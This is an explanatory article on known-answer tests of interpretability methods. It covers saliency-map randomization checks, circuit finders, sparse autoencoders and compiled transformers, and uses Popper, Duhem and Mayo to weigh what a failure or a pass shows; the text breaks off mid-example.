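# Known-answer tests of interpretability methods: what a failure refutes and what a pass confirms

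## Interpretability methods and systems with known answers

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. The question arises because people design how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns a claim about what the network computes, represents or relies on. The claim might be that an image classifier recognized a bird by its head rather than by the branch under it, or that one small part of a language model responds to legal terminology. Such claims are hard to check, even though they are easy to produce. One way to check a method is to run it on a system for which the experimenter already knows the right answer.

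### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function that works in layers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, called ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights, and once training ends they stay the same for every input.

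Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between an input and its output, so they change with every input. A layer's activations form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers who have a network on their own machines can read every activation in it, and can overwrite one in the middle of a computation to see what happens to the output.

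A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give about the smallest example there is, a function of two inputs with two weights:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient of this function with respect to its input is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$. If $w_1$ is 3 and $w_2$ is 0.1, a slight increase in $x_1$ changes the output thirty times as much as the same increase in $x_2$. In a network with many layers, the gradient depends on the input as well as the weights, and it describes the network's behavior only in a small neighborhood of that input. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Interpretability methods more often use the gradient of an output with respect to the input.

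Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately.

### Four kinds of claim

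A saliency map is an image that marks the input pixels that a given method identifies as important to a network's output. The simplest method uses the gradient directly. For a photograph of a junco (a small bird) that a classifier labels correctly, the gradient map is bright where a slight change to a pixel would change the "junco" score a lot, and dark where it would hardly change the score. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, average the maps of many noisy copies of the picture, or add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. All of them produce a map with the same shape as the input. A saliency map therefore concerns where the relevant information is in the picture, not what the network does with it.

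Claims about circuits concern the inside of the network. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Barez and colleagues define it formally as part of a graph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. After the tokens A B C A B, for instance, it predicts C. It needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C stores the information that B preceded it. The later head, working at the second B, finds that position and copies its token, C, into the prediction.

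Researchers first found circuits by hand, and several algorithms now search for them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey of open problems, describes one of these algorithms, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the whole network and goes through the connections one by one, deleting each one whose removal does not hurt performance on the task. The connections that remain form the proposed circuit, which is a claim about which parts of the network perform the task and which do not.

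A third family of methods asks which features a network represents, a feature being, roughly, something in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Single neurons turn out to be poor candidates, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

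$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the feature directions, and the coefficients $a_j$ are mostly zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover this sum. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of coefficients $\mathbf{z}$. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In the standard version, training minimizes

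$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each unit of the SAE is a latent, meant to stand for one feature of the network under study. In early work on small transformers, for instance, researchers found latents that responded to DNA sequences. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers prefer "latent" for the unit because "feature" has several meanings. The dictionaries are large. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, had 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activations. Anyone who treats a latent as standing for a feature in effect claims both that the network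 uses the latent's direction for that feature and that the latent's coefficient is above zero when the feature is present.

Circuits and latents do not come with labels. An automated description is a language model's written explanation of what a neuron, latent or other component responds to. The usual procedure is to run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages that activate the component most, and ask a language model what they have in common. If a neuron's activation is high wherever the word "blue" occurs and near zero elsewhere, the description should be something like "the word blue". Anyone can then test the description by using it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new passages and comparing the predictions with its real activations.

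### The missing answer key

If a method returns a circuit for some skill of a commercial chatbot, researchers cannot grade it, because nobody knows the chatbot's true circuit for that skill. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, give this as the reason researchers cannot validate their procedures for checking circuits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, similarly say that nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, so it is hard to find out why an SAE scores badly.

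Knowing what task a network performs does not reveal how the network performs it. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would do it by adding and carrying, but a small transformer trained on it learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Careful study of a network's internals can also leave its method uncertain. Since 2023, researchers have proposed three successive explanations of networks trained on group operations, a family of exactly defined mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. The second set of researchers argued that the first explanation was incomplete, and the third found both incomplete and offered a broader one. Barez and colleagues present this history as a warning that several explanations can fit all the observations made so far.

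Sharkey and colleagues list several indirect ways to check an explanation of a network: predicting the effect of overwriting an activation, explaining the network's odd mistakes, replacing part of the network with a handmade substitute, or using the explanation for an engineering purpose. These checks show whether an explanation predicts well or is useful. They do not compare it with the correct explanation, because none is available for an ordinary network. There may not always be exactly one correct explanation. The same attention head might be described as a device that copies the previous token or in terms of the matrices that do the copying, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

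### Building a system with a known answer

A testbed is a network, dataset or function that researchers build or choose so that they know the right answer to an interpretability question beforehand. That answer is called the ground truth. In a known-answer test, researchers run a method on the testbed and compare its output with the ground truth. A failure and a pass are not equally strong evidence about the method.

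Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages, in which researchers take a network apart, describe what the parts do, and then validate the descriptions. They place known-answer tests in the third stage. They distinguish validating a single hypothesis about one network from validating an entire method, and they want benchmarks with known explanations for validating methods. They say researchers can build a network with a known explanation by compiling a program into its weights or by enforcing a chosen explanation during training. They also mention separate benchmarks for individual stages, such as writing the descriptions. The field still lacked shared benchmarks in late 2026, when Barez and colleagues listed synthetic tasks with known circuits and toy models with known mechanisms as directions for developing them.

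Counting more broadly, there are six main ways to get an answer key.

- Randomize the network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with fresh random numbers, and in a separate experiment trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. With random weights, the experimenter knows that nothing the network learned is left; with shuffled labels, that there was no real relation between image and label to learn.

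- Compile a program into weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers with no training at all. One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Here the ground truth is complete: every step of the algorithm, and which component performs it.

- Train a network to follow a given circuit. One overwrites an activation in the network, makes the matching change in the intended circuit, and trains the network until the two give the same output. Gupta and colleagues also penalize the network whenever a component outside the circuit affects the result. This gives a list of which components carry which step and which ones should play no part in the task.

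- Generate synthetic activations. No language model is involved. A program picks a set of directions, decides at random which of them are active in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up; the SAE then trains on the sums. A test of feature recovery needs both the directions and their values on each sample, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, and the experimenter has both.

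- Write the function oneself. A benchmark called FIND hands an automated describer a function in place of a neuron. The describer can try inputs and look at the outputs, and must then say what the function does. Its authors know the definition.

- Plant a cue or a behavior by training. An experimenter might stamp a small colored square on every training picture of one class, so that a classifier can learn to go by the square. In language models the planted thing can be a rule: the models in *Pando* (2026) learned to make decisions according to a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, that the researchers had chosen. What the experimenter knows is the cue or rule behind the network's behavior. How the weights carry it out remains as unknown as in any other trained network.

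## Why a failure and a pass carry different weight

Suppose researchers take the compiled transformer that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. They know that one attention head does the averaging, because they put it there. They run a circuit-finding algorithm on it, and the algorithm returns a circuit without that head. Most people would conclude that the algorithm does not work, but if it had returned the right circuit, hardly anyone would conclude that it works on language models in general. Both reactions are reasonable, but they depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

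### The argument from a failure

Written out in full, the case against the algorithm has four premises:

1. The method's proponents claim that it recovers X under conditions C.
2. The testbed meets conditions C, and the researchers know X.
3. The method's output on the testbed is not X.
4. The implementation of the method and the scoring of its output are sound.

If all four hold, the claim is false. In the example, X is the circuit the researchers compiled, and C might be "any transformer that performs its task accurately".

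In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this form of inference. Scientists deduce predictions from a theory and other statements they already accept, then compare the predictions with experiments. A false prediction falsifies the theory. A true one supports it only for the time being, because a later test may still refute it. For example, however many white swans we observe, the next swan could be black and refute the claim that all swans are white.

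The argument requires a definite claim to refute, and proponents of interpretability methods do not always supply one. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to list the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if a key assumption failed. One of its examples is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues (2023) overwrote activations to locate the components that decide which name should complete a sentence about one person giving something to another, but they did not state the assumptions under which this procedure identifies the circuit. When C is missing, critics have to guess it, and defenders can always reply that nobody promised the method would work on this testbed.

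A claim can also be so broad that refuting it tells us little. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, noticed a trend in which critics construct a case that violates an interpretation method's assumptions and conclude that the method is not always faithful to the network. But an explanation is an approximation, so probably no useful method is always faithful. Such a counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that a method is usually right on the networks people care about. Testing that claim requires a sample of networks.

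The other premises can fail without anyone noticing. SAEs are designed for data in which only a few features are active at once, so a failure on synthetic data with most features active falls outside C. If X is a circuit and the researchers only trained the network to follow a rule, they do not know X. A poor scoring method can also make a sound method look wrong. If an algorithm ranks a network's connections correctly, but the experimenter keeps the top fifty when the true circuit has twenty, thirty of them will count as errors.

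### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, described the general difficulty early in the twentieth century. Physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. They derive it from the hypothesis together with a whole group of other theories. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ is the predicted observation, the inference is

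$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O, \quad \neg O \;\;\therefore\;\; \neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n$$

The experiment shows that the group contains at least one error, but not where the error is.

In one of Duhem's cases, the physicist F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in a ray of polarized light is parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that two crossing beams should then produce alternating dark and light bands. He looked for the bands with a photographic plate, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the result if intensity corresponds to potential energy instead. The score in a known-answer test, like Wiener's photographic plate, is a measurement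 used to reach a verdict, and it also depends on a theory of its own.

The missing attention head could therefore mean that the claim about the algorithm is false, that the compiled network falls outside the algorithm's conditions, or that someone made a mistake in the code or the scoring. Popper accepted this point in a passage that *Karl Popper on Logic of Falsification* (2010) reproduces. He wrote that the inference falsifies the whole system of statements behind a prediction, and that one cannot single out any statement as the false one. Researchers who still conclude that the claim about the algorithm is false are assuming that all the other premises are correct, and by Duhem's reasoning their conclusion deserves only as much confidence as those premises do.

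Blaming another assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. That led them to Neptune in 1846. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* contrasts this with Mercury, whose orbit also failed to fit. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later provided the first satisfactory explanation of Mercury's orbit.

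The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper considered rescuing a theory legitimate if the rescue leads to new predictions that could themselves turn out false. The proposal of an eighth planet did, since astronomers could point a telescope at its calculated position. By the same rule, someone who considers a compiled transformer an unfair test of a circuit finder should say what kind of network the algorithm will succeed on, so that others can check. If the reply to every failure is that the testbed was too artificial, the claim that the algorithm works has very little content left. Popper (1963) wrote in *Science as Falsification* that a theory's admirers can always rescue it in this way, but only by lowering its scientific status.

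Interpretability researchers are better placed than Duhem's physicists to find the cause of a failure. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can examine every wheel separately. Researchers who build their own testbeds can often work like the watchmaker, because they can keep the method and change the network, or keep the network and score a solution they know is correct.

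### The easier-case argument

Critics also use failures on testbeds to argue that a method that cannot handle a simple system will not handle a complicated one. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives a similar reason for sticking to very simple examples: if people disagree even about those, there is little hope for complex problems.

A method's failure on a testbed implies that it will fail on real networks only if the testbed is easier in every respect that matters to the method. A testbed can be small and well understood without meeting that condition. For example, the weights of a compiled transformer do not come from training, so a method that depends on regularities created by training will not find them there.

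For SAEs, one such respect is how much feature directions overlap, because more overlap makes them harder for the SAE to tell apart. The typical overlap between two random directions in $d$ dimensions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is about 0.32 in a toy dataset with 10 dimensions and about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. The toy dataset is therefore harder for the SAE in this respect, even though it is far easier for a person to inspect.

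*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) opens with a related warning against unchecked intuition. A normal distribution in one dimension has most of its mass near the center, but in many dimensions nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell at some distance from the center, like a soap bubble. With 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a random point typically lies between 30 and 33 units from the center. The example is equally a reason not to assume that a method will behave on a large network as it did on a small one, whether it passed or failed the test.

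The easier-case argument is much stronger when researchers know why the method failed. Suppose the algorithm dropped an attention head because a second head did the same job, so that removing either one alone made no difference. If real networks also contain such duplicates, the algorithm will probably fail there in the same way.

### What a pass leaves open

The argument from a failure does not work in reverse. A method that returns the right circuit, as a valid method would, may still be invalid, because something else may have produced the right answer. For example, an edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the classifier. If the classifier does rely on a bird's outline, the filter's output would look like an excellent saliency map. Leavitt and Morcos point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasize edges and that people find edges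 striking, so the maps tend to look right whether or not they reflect anything about the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map with crisp outlines, is a frequent example.

Passing a test that an earlier method failed is also weak evidence that a new method is reliable. According to Leavitt and Morcos, some researchers who exposed flaws in saliency methods then designed more robust ones, and other researchers later found significant limitations in those.

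How researchers run the test can also produce a pass. If they try many settings of an algorithm and report the one whose circuit best matches the answer key, the match shows little. Mayo compares this to a Texan who shoots at the side of a barn, paints bull's-eyes around the tightest clusters of holes, and is taken for a marksman.

Popper counted a confirmation only if the prediction was risky. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and if the 1919 expedition had found no such shift, the result would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could explain anything a person might do. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water acts out of feelings of inferiority, and so does a man who jumps in to save the child. A saliency method that yields a plausible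 map for any network has much the same problem as Adler's theory.

Mayo turned Popper's idea into a requirement on tests. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) writes that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and, with high probability, would have done worse on the test if it were false. Mayo calls a test that meets this requirement severe.

Mayo's book illustrates this with what is in effect a known-answer test. Muriel Bristol-Roach refused a cup of tea from the statistician R. A. Fisher because the milk had gone in first, and Fisher decided to find out whether she could really taste the difference. The person who prepares the cups has the answer key. If a taster gets 9 cups out of 16 right, nobody should be impressed, since someone who merely guesses will do at least that well 40% of the time. The chance of guessing all 16 is 1 in 65,536. (Bristol-Roach,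 Mayo reports, got every cup right.)

Another of Mayo's examples shows when success on known cases carries over to unknown ones. Before a trip to Britain, Mayo steps on three different scales, and all of them register the extra three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. After the trip, they all show that she has gained more than four pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. Mayo argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if the scales were accurate for objects of known weight and misleading only for her. The inference is convincing because a scale works the same way whatever is on it. We often don't know whether this is true of an interpretability method. For example, nobody knows in advance whether an SAE works the same way on a language model's activations as on synthetic sums of random directions. Passes on several testbeds with different peculiarities would help,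 just as using several scales does.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to compare the two results directly. In terms of odds, it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{invalid})}$$

and the same formula holds with "fail" in place of "pass". Suppose the odds are even to begin with, a valid method passes with probability 0.95, and an invalid one passes with probability 0.6. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and raises the belief that the method is valid from 0.50 to 0.61. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.4, or one eighth, and lowers the belief to 0.11. On this test a failure is far more informative than a pass.

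Suppose there is a 30% chance that the testbed is unfit, and that on an unfit testbed either kind of method passes with probability 0.4. A valid method then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785, and an invalid one with probability 0.54. After a pass, the probability that the method is valid is 0.59, almost the same as when the testbed was assumed to be fit. After a failure it is 0.32, so the method is doubtful rather than almost refuted. The failure also raises the probability that the testbed is unfit from 0.30 to 0.53, so some of the blame moves from the method to the test, as Duhem's argument suggests it should.

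The table also includes a severe test, which an invalid method passes only 5% of the time, and a very hard test, which even a valid method usually fails.

| Test | Valid method passes | Invalid method passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Lenient, testbed perhaps unfit | 0.785 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Severe | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
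| Severe, testbed perhaps unfit | 0.785 | 0.155 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Very hard | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

A pass and a failure are equally informative on the severe test, but a pass is more informative on the very hard test. Which result carries more weight therefore depends on the test. A false prediction shows that at least one of its premises is false, while a true prediction proves none of them, but this logical asymmetry does not determine how much either result should change confidence in the method. Passes of interpretability tests are weak evidence mainly because many of the tests have been lenient.

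Mayo would not accept this as a calculation of severity. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and Mayo warns against weighing a hypothesis against a rival when the two do not cover every possibility. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favors "90% of swans are white", but it hardly tests whether the true figure is 90% or 30%. In the worked example, "invalid" covers every remaining case only because it groups random guessers with methods that fail only on large networks. The 0.6 is an average over all of them that nobody has measured. Mayo's own account has a similar problem. According to *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, one has to know all the alternative hypotheses in advance to judge how severe an experimental test is. Researchers can at least run a test on a few methods they know to be useless, such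 as an edge detector or a randomly chosen circuit, and see how many pass.

### Falsifiable interpretability

How severe a test can be depends partly on how researchers word the claim. Leavitt and Morcos show this with successive versions of a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to one feature. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) cannot fail, because nobody can say what would count against it. A more specific version predicts that if selectivity is important, such neurons should exist. This could be false, but some selective neurons may well appear by chance, so finding them is weak evidence. The version they call strong predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, which predicts that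 if the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, switching off those directions should do more damage.

Leavitt and Morcos had reason to be suspicious of selective neurons. In an earlier experiment, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some classes of image much more than to others. Selectivity turned out to be unnecessary, and reducing it sometimes improved the networks' performance. They mainly recommend testing specific, falsifiable hypotheses, and they add that researchers must be able to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the system under study. This is Duhem's problem again, and a testbed helps with it only to the extent that researchers understand the testbed better than the method.

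Calls for falsifiable claims have since become common. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), for instance, adopts a definition under which an explanation of a network's mechanism is valid only if it yields testable predictions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods on these standards, and none meets all three. SAEs get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility. The ratings are judgments based on earlier studies, not results from a common test, but some of the evidence is concrete. One of those studies found an SAE feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

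Two incompatible explanations can pass the same test. In one example, a model translates English into Spanish, and one of its neurons controls whether the word for "doctor" comes out masculine. In the toy training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One researcher says that the neuron detects doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Another says that it detects men. Both explanations are falsifiable, and both fit every sentence that resembles the training data. Their predictions differ for a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, where the neuron should be active if it detects doctors but not if it detects men.

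## Saliency maps on networks with randomized weights

A saliency map is supposed to reflect what a network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomizing a trained network's weights and computing its maps again. If a map stays the same, it did not depend on the learned weights, however convincing it looks. Their study made this kind of check common practice, partly because the standard is so low that failing it is hard to excuse.

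### How the methods compute their maps

Let $x$ be an image and $S(x)$ the network's score for one class, such as "junco". The gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the value of that pixel:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient and gradient times input can rank inputs differently. For the earlier function with weights 3 and 0.1, the gradient gives $x_1$ a much higher score than $x_2$. But at the input (0.1, 5), gradient times input gives (0.3, 0.5), because $x_2$ contributes more to that output.

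Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a blank image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\nabla S(p_t)\,dt,\qquad p_t=(1-t)\,\bar{x}+t\,x$$

Here $\nabla S(p_t)$ is the gradient at the point $p_t$, which moves from the baseline to the image as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The values in the map add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$. Averaging the gradient along this path helps when the score has leveled off near $x$ and the gradient there is close to zero, even though the object in the image raised the score.

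Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. The ordinary gradient calculation works backward from the output, one layer at a time, and passes a value back through each ReLU only if the unit was active on the image. Guided backpropagation also requires the value coming back to be positive. Its maps are much cleaner than gradient maps.

GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. GradCAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per filter, sums the feature maps using these weights, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heat map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

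### Two ways to erase what a network learned

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers. The cascading version starts at the top layer, which computes the class scores, and randomizes downward until the whole network is random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The other version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained, which shows whether a map depends on that layer. They also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Drawing the random numbers from a normal or a uniform distribution made no difference.

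The label test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The test then compares the network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. Since the weights in this test come from training, a method's failure cannot be excused on the ground that the method was never meant for random weights.

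Neither test requires anyone to know what the correct map looks like, only that the map ought to change.

Whether a map counts as changed depends on how similarity is measured. Spearman's rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. Adebayo and colleagues computed it with and without the signs of the values. The sign indicates whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score, so the unsigned version compares which pixels matter but ignores the direction of their effect. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. Another measure compares the orientation of edges. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

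### What changed and what did not

Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps hardly changed, and these methods also failed the label test. For one X-ray, taken from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation map from a trained network was practically indistinguishable from the map from a network with entirely random weights.

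Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug kept the guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the guided backpropagation map still did not change when they randomized the last layer. That is enough for the method to fail the test, because the last layer produces the prediction. The evidence from fully randomized networks is weaker.

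After randomization, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still visibly showed the object, but their signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero. Multiplying by the input explains both findings. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. One random gradient, (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.6), gives the map (0, 0, 0.3, −0.6), and another, (−0.2, 0.9, −0.7, 0.4), gives (0, 0, −0.7, 0.4). Both maps highlight the same two pixels, because the other two are black, but the signs are opposite. Adebayo and colleagues ran this experiment on real images, using random vectors in place of the gradient. Whether integrated gradients passed therefore depends on whether the comparison counts signs, and displaying only absolute values hides the sign changes.

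Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed to an edge detector, whose output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. They also showed how edges can get into a map. Their example was a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all the resulting units. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

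where $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, and $w_{km}$ is the weight between the pixel and the unit $k$ rows and $m$ columns away. In a uniform patch of the picture all the nearby units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Where an edge crosses the neighborhood, some units are active and others are not, and the gradient differs. Even the plain gradient therefore traces edges in this network, whatever the filter has learned.

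"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that if a method's output does not change under some transformation, the method is unsuitable for any task in which that transformation matters. A map that is the same for a trained and a random network cannot help anyone debug the network, find outliers in the data or explain what relationship the network learned. It may still carry information about the architecture, which someone who only needs that could use. The paper describes the study as a stepping stone toward stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

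### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

A mathematical analysis from the same year reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, began with a network that has one convolutional layer, random weights and a layer of class scores on top. Filter $i$ is a vector of weights $w_i$ that looks at a small patch $y$ of the picture, and its unit is active when $w_i\cdot y>0$. For this patch the plain gradient is

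$$\sum_i v_i\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

where $v_i$ is the weight from the unit to the class score, and the last factor is 1 for active units and 0 for the others. The $v_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and the sum is noise.

Guided backpropagation sets the negative $v_i$ to zero, so nothing cancels any more, and the sum is close to a multiple of the average active filter. The active filters are random vectors that have only one thing in common, which is that they all point to the same side as $y$. Their components at right angles to $y$ average out, and only the direction of $y$ remains. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights,

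$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Each patch thus comes back roughly as it was, and together the patches make up the original picture, whichever class one asks about.

The number of filters the averaging needs depends on the patch size. For 3×3 filters on a color image, at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. The effect disappears without small patches. In an experiment with a picture of a tabby cat, a fully connected network, in which every unit takes the whole image as input, returned noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units, it produced a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

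After training, filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out and guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. To find out which layers do the filtering, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the lower layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and left the upper ones random. The map changed as they added trained convolutional layers. Once those were in place, using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. This fits the corrected version of the weight test, in which the early layers affect the map and the last ones do not.

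They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. The experiment used no random weights, so guided backpropagation's failure is not limited to random networks.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods fail the weight test for a different reason. These methods replace the gradient with a score called relevance, which they pass backward from the class score to the pixels. One common rule, the $z^+$ rule, divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, and the map is

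$$r_0=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r_n$$

where $r_n$ selects the class.

Imagine a network with two pixels, two units in each layer and two classes, cat and dog. To keep the arithmetic short, let every layer have the same matrix $A$, whose columns show how each unit's relevance splits between the two units below:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.56\\0.28&0.44\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0.688&0.624\\0.312&0.376\end{pmatrix},\quad A^8\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.667&0.666\\0.333&0.334\end{pmatrix}$$

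The first column is the map for "cat" and the second the map for "dog". With one layer the maps disagree about which pixel matters more. With eight layers both put two thirds of the relevance on the first pixel. The product approaches

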